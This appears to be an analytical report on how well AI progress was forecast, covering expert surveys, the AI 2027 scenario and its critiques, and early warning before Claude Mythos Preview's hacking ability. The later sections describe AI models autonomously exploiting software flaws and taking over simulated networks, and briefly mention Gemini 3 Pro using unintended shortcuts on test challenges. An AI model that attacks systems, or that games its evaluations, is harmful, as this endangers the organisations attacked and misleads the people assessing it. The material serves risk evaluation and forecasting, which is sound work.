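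The largest miss was on a question with no past trend to extrapolate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the month before, though formal validation could take several years. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance was the same each year, that is only about 6% a year. Todd had given 7% for the whole period to December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

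Progress on FrontierMath gave forecasters a partial clue, but they would still have had to guess what score, if any, meant that a model could do original mathematics.

### Can AI systems do the forecasting?

AI systems now make forecasts too, at far lower cost than a panel. Most are ordinary frontier models in a scaffold that has them search for sources and work through the question before giving a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay from about July 2026, describes a forecast that took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. It concludes that the best systems and the best human forecasters are too close to tell apart.

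The evidence for this comes mainly from Metaculus. Professional forecasters score 36 on its scale. The essay estimates that the best AI systems score about 31 and are improving by 0.9 points a month, which would bring them level in roughly six months. The 31 is an extrapolation that extends a line from May to July and then adds nine months of progress to account for good scaffolds. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, two people finished ahead of the best AI system, made by the company Preseen. Partway through the summer contest, a Preseen system was in 40th place. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, so a contest of this size can't show who is better. The essay also reports that one founder's system turned $35 into $2 million on a betting site, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

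ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is meant to give a steadier comparison by measuring AI systems against forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform those forecasts by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) lists objections to reading much into such a result. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but many of the objections came from the LEAP respondents. The human scores date from one exercise in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. Developers also enter many systems,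 and tests are held every two weeks. If fifty independent entries each had a 2% chance of passing the human mark by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

A more serious problem is that AI systems may be poor at forecasting science. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. They tested six models, up to GPT-5.4, on results that came after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 chose the successful method from four options 79% of the time. But no model correctly answered more than 53% of the yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, while always answering no would have scored 57%.

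The dates the models predicted for advances were also too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4 and by three years for the older GPT-4o. The test exaggerates this error because every advance had happened by March 2026, so GPT-5.4's predictions could be years too late but only a few months too early. The models also lacked the elaborate scaffolds that forecasting companies use, and Wu and colleagues found that letting them search older sources improved their answers.

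Even an AI system that truly matched superforecasters would be weakly qualified to forecast AI, because Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than any other group. When two AI forecasters gave a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI a 1% and a 2.2% chance, Astral Codex Ten rejected their estimates, partly because AI experts had previously done better than superforecasters on AI. An AI system that has learned to expect slow change, which is usually right about politics, would underestimate AI as superforecasters did.

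### What seeing the numbers changed

No version of the 2025 survey left out the current scores, so their effect is hard to isolate. Hypermind also showed its forecasters the current score in 2021, and they still missed the MATH result by 38 points. By 2025, forecasters had several more years of benchmark history, and AI Digest's respondents followed the field closely. Either difference could explain much of the improvement.

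o3 arrived during the survey, which provided the closest thing to an experiment on how the current score affects forecasts. People who answered before it arrived saw a FrontierMath record of 2% and forecast about 11%, which multiplies the odds by six. People who answered after saw a record of 24% and forecast about 51%, which multiplies the odds by a little over three. The second group expected less relative progress but came much closer to the result because it started from an up-to-date score. The groups were not random, since people chose when to answer, but the 40-point difference is too large for that alone to explain. Seeing a current score therefore seems to improve one-year forecasts a great deal. Outdated figures also made the forecasts for Cybench and revenue worse.

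Seeing the scores helped forecasters much less in predicting the pace of progress. Cotra and Todd both knew the recent trend but forecast a pace between it and the older one, and the LEAP experts forecast as if the older trend still held. A longer chart would not have settled which trend to extrapolate, because it contained both.

The outdated starting points are easier to fix. An organiser can ask the question again whenever a model sets a record, as Cotra in effect did in March, instead of relying on January's answers all year. Human panels are too slow and expensive to consult this often. An AI forecaster that costs $8 a question could answer the same day, and people who know the field could then check its answer against the trend.

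## AI 2027: a scenario built from a trend and expert judgement

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own programming in March 2027 and develops superintelligent AI later that year. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The project also published its forecasting code, so outsiders could check how it got from METR's task-length trend to 2027.

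The date in AI 2027 was the year its authors thought most likely for human-level AI when they published, not their median forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote the main points, including the timing, as what they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland's median for the automation of programming was 2030, and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028.

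### From a task-length trend to a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a developer would have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing budget, the developer could run 30 copies of this AI for every research engineer it has, and each copy would work 30 times as fast as the developer's best engineer.

Their simpler method extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and assumes the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and faster recent estimates. The forecasters then judged what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic said 1.5 months of work, while Lifland said ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed were not top experts. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. They added about four months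 for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release, and allowed for AI speeding up research.

They also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down. A shrinking doubling time makes growth faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes *T* months, *n* doublings take:

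time = *T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

With *T* at 4.5 months, the total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are. At a constant doubling time, *n* doublings take *nT* months. Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 working hours, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's is 20,000 hours, which is just over 16 doublings from the same starting point. The table starts in March 2025 and leaves out the other adjustments.

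| Doubling time | Horizon of 250 hours | Horizon of 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | January 2031 | September 2034 |
| 4.5 months throughout | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 4.5 months, then 10% shorter each time | August 2027 | April 2028 |

Whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks changes the date for Lifland's threshold by three years, all by itself. If it shrinks, the date also depends little on what a superhuman coder must be able to do. Making the required horizon 80 times as long then adds less than 8 months, compared with 28 months if the doubling time is constant.

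Early data could not show whether the doubling time was constant or shrinking. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives a horizon of 1.9 hours by April 2026, and a shrinking one gives 2.4 hours. METR estimated 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month. That is above both forecasts, and the uncertainty in such measurements is far larger than the half-hour gap between the forecasts. The two forecasts don't differ by a factor of two until October 2026.

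### The judged gaps

Lifland put more weight on a different method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the point when models score 1.5 on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems. This is roughly what the best human could score with eight hours per problem. The forecasters then judged how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, it would take to get from such a model to one that can do the real work of an AI company. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates.

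| Gap to cross, in months | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests to check against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
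| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Median date for a superhuman coder | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |

All three columns use the same method, but their dates are up to five years apart. Lifland and Jurkovic had usable data for the length of projects and for cost and speed. They say they estimated the other gaps "much less rigorously".

*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which discusses FutureSearch's forecast, warns that it is hard to consider every factor when working inside a model. All the forecasters seem to have agreed, because they moved their dates later when they allowed for factors outside the models: Lifland to 2030, Jurkovic to 2028 and FutureSearch to 2033.

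A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that this kind of forecast has a bad record, because people misjudge what a task requires and discover new gaps after the old ones have closed. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, though people did once think chess required general intelligence. The "anything else" row is meant to cover undiscovered gaps, and nobody can estimate it from data. There is now some evidence on one of the known gaps. METR's tests in November 2026 found models much weaker on tasks without a clear way to check the result, and Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company work also suggests a large gap. Both fit FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months better than Jurkovic's estimate of three.

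### The case against the curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist writing as titotal, is the most detailed criticism. It objects mainly to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, which makes the horizon infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the full simulation still gave a median date of 2035.

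The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the nanosecond example, but it also means that the two values have to be chosen together, and the original simulation did not link them.

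They gave two reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth. First, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI arrives, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. Second, long projects depend heavily on planning and noticing mistakes. Those skills are much the same for a one-year project as for a two-year one, so later doublings should need less new ability. By December 2025 they thought they should have given this kind of growth a probability of more than 45%.

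titotal doubts that the later doublings are easier for AI, because models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. The argument from infinity has a different weakness. It shows that growth must speed up eventually, but the forecast needs the speed-up to begin at a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's own intuition is that it becomes substantial at tasks of weeks to months. He estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings without first working out what his answers implied for the model. They implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. The project's next model used 8% as its median for the whole range.

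titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the past closely. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months by then. Six curves, each with a plausible story attached, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

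### Errors in the code

Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were adding only 3% to 30%. This exposed an error in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI tripling the pace of software research, when Lifland had intended an 87% increase. Correcting the error moved the median date nine months later.

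titotal found, too, that a widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not come from the model at all. The authors later discovered that the graph had an error of its own, which made it rise too fast during 2025.

They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Johnson's suggestions led to the largest single change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort, which added 13 months to the forecast. The corrections alone, without any news about AI, moved the median of Lifland's trend-based model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The new median was well inside the original 80% range of 2025 to 2039, but readers who remembered only the year 2027 were relying on a figure that came partly from a programming error.

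### Predictions with a measurable outcome

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
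| Growth of the 80% time horizon | a path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The coding benchmark was the clearest miss. The scenario had models rising from 72% to 85% by mid 2025, but they reached only 74.5%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), by a co-author of the scenario, explains that "mid 2025" meant the end of August. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), lists higher scores of 80% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. These probably come from setups that make several attempts and submit the best one. By either set of figures, models had not reached 85% by the deadline, though they had passed it by April 2026.

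How accurate the time horizon forecast looks depends on which prediction is graded. Progress was slightly ahead of the model's own path but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty graph showed. The model's path steepens over time, so it was easiest to match early on. It reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's 50% horizon of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra implies an 80% horizon of perhaps 4 to 10 hours in September. Reaching 120 hours by December would take at least three and a half doublings in about three months, so AI has fallen well behind the scenario on the measure used to build the forecast.

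The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters attributes the low score mainly to a lower estimate of the initial speed-up, rather than to slower growth since. The overall figure of 65% is an average over categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of these predictions are about computing power.

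In mid-2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again and put reality at 70% to 90% of its pace. The update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for a coding score, which had missed by most of the predicted gain, so the new estimate doesn't show that AI had caught up with the scenario. The largest error was now in the prediction about public attention to AI.

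Even accurate near-term forecasts would be little evidence for the later dates. Three of the AI Futures Project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 people in the 2025 survey. But the project reports that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### Predictions without one

The authors judged most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions for 2025 to be on pace. Coding agents became useful enough to change programmers' work, while agents for everyday errands impressed people in demonstrations but did not catch on. These are real successes, but the authors' standard was loose. For example, AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The authors saw no especially large use of that kind but still counted the prediction as correct in spirit. They admit that another passage,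 on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they wrote it.

Some security-related developments came earlier than in the scenario, where a model that could give substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons appears in late 2025. Anthropic had already tightened its safeguards against this in May 2025, and OpenAI raised its risk rating in July. The authors grade the prediction as on track. The same fictional model is also good at hacking. In early 2026, the authors thought real models were very good at helping human hackers, but they were unsure what the models could do alone.

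Security improved more slowly than in the scenario, where OpenBrain can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal employees by mid-2026. The authors doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by then, but saw no sign of it. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead.

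### How the forecasts moved

On 31 December 2025, the project replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how human researchers, computing power and AI together improve software. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder if it would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

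| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 (automated coder) | late 2029 | early 2030s | corrected modelling, and slower progress than in the scenario |
| Early April 2026 | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount | METR's revised tasks and stronger new models |
| Mid-2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | new ways of setting the milestone |

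During 2025 the authors' estimate of the current doubling time also rose from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. The AI Futures Project then reversed direction within three months, and Kokotajlo moved his median earlier by about a year and a half, mostly because of the same few METR measurements that changed Cotra's mind.

By mid-2026 the authors wanted to depend less on the time horizon, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now give most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated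 coder would arrive in spring 2028.

This target is much easier to determine. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months to the wait. The starting value matters more, because the wait grows from 21 months to 33 if current uplift is 1.2 instead of 2. The main evidence for an uplift of 2 is surveys of AI companies' employees.

The authors also extrapolated company revenue. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from uplift, revenue and the time horizon, which made him more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but concede that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

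### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa built a much smaller model than the AI Futures Model in about 15 hours, and published it in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33, and doesn't use the time horizon. Kwa left the time horizon out because the AI Futures Model is extremely sensitive to how fast the doubling time shrinks. Changing that one number can move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

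Kwa's model tracks *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, and AI's share takes almost no time, so:

speed-up of research labour = 1/(1 − *f*)

Automating half the tasks doubles the speed of research, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The share of tasks automated follows an S-curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows. Faster research then improves the software, with diminishing returns. Kwa deliberately made cautious assumptions, for example that automation never reaches 100% and that AI with superhuman judgement about which experiments to run gives no separate boost. Even so, the model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

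From this and similar variations, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His result shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require a shrinking doubling time. It is not independent confirmation, though, because he describes his inputs as educated guesses taken from other timeline models and from asking around. For example, he estimates that software efficiency must increase by a factor of about 4.5 to 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%. He also could not test the model on past data, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

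### What an explicit model adds

When a forecaster extends a trend by eye and adjusts it by instinct, nobody else can find the mistakes. Lifland and Jurkovic published their code, which let an outsider find an error that shifted their forecast by nine months. They also listed their estimate of each gap beside FutureSearch's, so readers can see why FutureSearch's date is years later. The later AI Futures Model is also explicit, which let Kwa identify one assumption that can move its date by 21 years. Sarma and colleagues want institutions to test influential models this way routinely, as they do in climate science. For AI 2027, a physicist did much of this testing in their spare time.

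None of this scrutiny produced evidence for the inputs. Publishing the 10% shrinkage let people argue about it, but it was still a guess after the simulation ran. titotal thinks nobody should base important decisions on a model with so little support. The authors answer that people have to decide anyway, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

Lifland's record suggests that intuition improved his forecast. In April 2025 his preferred model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he set his overall median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. By mid-2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, and he was still adding time for the same reason, but less than before.

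## Cyberattack ability: was there warning before Claude Mythos Preview?

AI 2027 imagined that a model good at hacking would appear in late 2025. The closest real event came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Google had designed an alarm for this kind of ability in 2024, and British government testers had been measuring it since 2023.

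### An alarm set below the dangerous level

In 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published tests for dangerous AI abilities, along with forecasts of those abilities that it had commissioned. In May of that year, the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* made regular testing company policy and included plans to forecast when dangerous abilities would arrive.

The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. The 2024 version had two for hacking. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security, and the enablement level if it could help an amateur carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting a country's critical infrastructure. Google's later reports use "uplift" for a similar level.

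Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level. A model that reaches the threshold could reach the critical level before Google next runs the tests. In 2024, Google planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The threshold therefore had to be low enough to trigger an alert while a model was still at least one testing interval away from the critical level.

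If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold increase would take about nine months. An alert threshold set exactly that far below the critical level could give anything from nine months' notice to almost none, depending on when the tests fall. If a model scores just below the threshold in one round of tests, effective compute may be six times greater by the next round, so the alert goes off when the model is already close to the critical level.

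The method also assumes that ability does not jump by more than the margin from one round to the next, an assumption Google calls "approximate continuity". Google said it would pause deployment or development, or add further measures such as more precise tests, if a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready.

### Four Gemini models reach the threshold

A March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Google model to reach the alert threshold for hacking. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, says models may reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future". Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card is dated 1 August 2025, also reached the alert threshold.

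Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes a much larger step. Google's main hacking test had 12 hard challenges, each covering one difficult part of an attack. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It used unintended shortcuts on two of the 11, but Google's experts counted both because they judged that it could probably have solved them without the shortcuts.

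Google scored generously, giving a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counting the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would have an 87% chance of solving a challenge in 200 attempts. This scoring is reasonable for a test meant to give warning, because an attacker can also keep trying.

Google had expected these challenges to become too easy, so it had worked with an outside company on 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, and Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. By November 2025, Google's model had almost finished one set of challenges and scored zero on the other, so neither set could show how quickly the danger was approaching. The zero also didn't rule out some ability, because a model able to solve a fifth of all such challenges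 would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing all 13.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the harder set as CyScenarioBench, a benchmark by the company Irregular, which told Epoch AI that different laboratories' scores were comparable. Mythos Preview, announced five months after Google's report, completed 29.2% of its runs on the benchmark. A forecaster could not have predicted this from Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero, which gave no trend to extrapolate.

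In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and had also reached the alert threshold, but was still below the critical level. It was the fourth model to set off the alert in eleven months. The first three alerts were false alarms about Google's own models, since the models Google tested next did not reach the critical level. The first alert looks much better as a warning about the industry, because a rival's model with serious hacking ability arrived within a year.

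An alert that stays on also stops providing new information. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in a version published ten days after the Mythos announcement, lets the company test more often or adjust its thresholds if progress is too fast for the margin. Google can also update a threshold when a model has reached it but is still far from the critical level. This would make the next alert more informative, but it depends on Google correctly judging how far the model is from the critical level, which the alert was meant to help it do.

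### The attacker as well as the model

Google's critical level for uplift concerns how much a model helps an attacker, but its challenges measure what the model can do alone. To connect the two, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage had cost the attackers, and Google estimated how much of that stage AI could automate. Google therefore relies largely on expert judgement to infer risk from a test score.

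Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for measuring the help directly. They would give the same tasks to people with ordinary tools, to the model alone, and to people working with the model. The uplift is then:

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it

If people complete 10% of the tasks without the model and 30% with it, *U* is 3. If they complete none without it and some with it, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of an entirely new ability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

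Such experiments take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past ones to learn how uplift depends on benchmark scores. A developer could then use a new model's scores to forecast its uplift, and run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would suit early warning well, but it needs a collection of sound past experiments. They say the existing ones have too few participants, often lack a control group and use incompatible methods. The approach is also less useful for a model that can carry out most of an attack alone, because the person's skill hardly matters.

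### Britain's measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from many developers, so its results are a better guide to the whole industry than Google's tests of Gemini. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025.

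The AI Security Institute also measures time horizons for hacking, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. A government that wanted to act before the horizon grew tenfold would have had about 27 months at the November pace and about 16 at the February pace, almost a year less.

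Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did significantly better than even the faster estimate of the trend implied. The institute had warned that its curve was an imperfect description of past results and not a prediction, but anyone planning for the next model had little else to extrapolate from.

The estimate may have understated the trend because it limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. A well-funded attacker could afford the 100 million tokens that the institute allowed in its simulations of longer attacks, where models were still making progress as they approached the limit.

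### What Mythos Preview could do

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate for the model on expert-level tasks. These tasks test individual skills, so the institute also used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

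Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average but never finished, so counting steps gives more warning than counting finished attacks. Turning the number of steps into a forecast is harder. If every step were equally difficult, a model that averaged 16 steps would have about a 95% chance of completing each step and about a 22% chance of finishing the attack. Such a model would fail all ten attempts, as Opus 4.6 did, about 8% of the time. Bad luck could therefore explain the result, but a few especially hard steps are at least as likely an explanation. To forecast the first complete attack, a tester would need to know which steps were stopping the models.

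The simulated company was an easy target because it had no staff or software defending it, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say how it would do against good defences. In these first tests the model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The institute later reported that the version Anthropic gave to the Glasswing organisations completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI.

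This is close to the critical level for autonomy in Google's 2024 framework, which covers fully automated attacks on organisations with weak security. It falls somewhat short because a person had to point the model at the network and provide access. Google still rated Gemini 2.5 Pro on the autonomy level in May 2025, but its last two reports before Mythos Preview, in November 2025 and February 2026, covered only the uplift level. They therefore left out the level that best described Mythos Preview's abilities.

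### Seven months ahead of the trend

Hacking involves at least two abilities: finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, or working out how to use it to do something the software should prevent. Epoch AI's review, published on 11 June 2026, considers them separately because Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score per model, using a modified version of its capability index. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

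A forecaster extending this line would have expected Mythos Preview's level of ability in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the interval. If Opus 4.6, released in February, was on the line, Anthropic then made about nine months of ordinary progress in two months. At the growth rate assumed earlier, that would have used up the whole margin in Google's 2024 design. However, Opus 4.6 was probably already above the line, which would make the gain smaller. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research institute IAPS, calls the gain a notable jump.

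Nobody had this line before April, however. Epoch AI drew it afterwards, partly from two benchmarks that came out after the first comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. One of them, ExploitGym, tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws. The two models looked about equal on older benchmarks because those were close to saturation. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench, the benchmark on which the 2025 survey's forecast was 20 points too low. A forecaster with only the older benchmarks would have underestimated the jump, even with the new model's scores.

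Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks this explains much of the argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's 7-month estimate is for the stronger April version. It also had to guess the highest possible score on some benchmarks. It set the ceiling for ExploitGym at 65%, because the benchmark's creators thought only 60% to 70% of the flaws could be fully exploited. Any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

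People disagree about whether the jump should have been a surprise. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Mythos Preview fits the earlier trend if you account for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. He adds that this renewed ability is effectively a break in the trend. If he is right, the best warning would have come from knowing what Anthropic was training, which few people outside the company could have known.

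### More flaws found, or more money spent looking

Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 such flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview.

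The dramatic rise does not show that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort. If organisations had spent that much on searching with an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws. A fair test would give both models the same code and budget.

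The programmers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, came close to running such a test. They had already searched its code with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did noticeably better than the earlier tools. But curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers.

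AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even small models with openly available weights could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this is weaker evidence than the curl case.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These advantages could still make a large practical difference. If one report in ten is real, staff must check about ten reports to find each real flaw, but if half are real, they must check only about two.

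The disclosure figures arrive too late to give early warning. Organisations take time to record a flaw after finding it, and Glasswing's members were using the model before Anthropic announced it. A rise in disclosures in April 2026 could only confirm that something had already changed.

### How much notice each signal gave

The table counts back from 7 April 2026. Where a source gives only a month, the notice is approximate.

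| Signal | Date | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Google defines critical levels for hacking | May 2024 | 23 months |
| Models begin to complete the UK institute's expert-level tasks | April 2025 | 12 months |
| Google reports an alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 11 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reaches the alert threshold | August 2025 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro solves 11 of 12 hard challenges | November 2025 | 5 months |
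| UK institute estimates a doubling time of 8 months | November 2025 | 5 months |
| UK institute shortens it to 4.7 months | February 2026 | 2 months |
| Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show further gains | February 2026 | 2 months |

There was plenty of warning that dangerous hacking ability was coming, but almost none that it would arrive in April. The early signals gave the most notice but no date. The signals from February correctly suggested that progress was speeding up, but they left two months to respond and still pointed to a later arrival.

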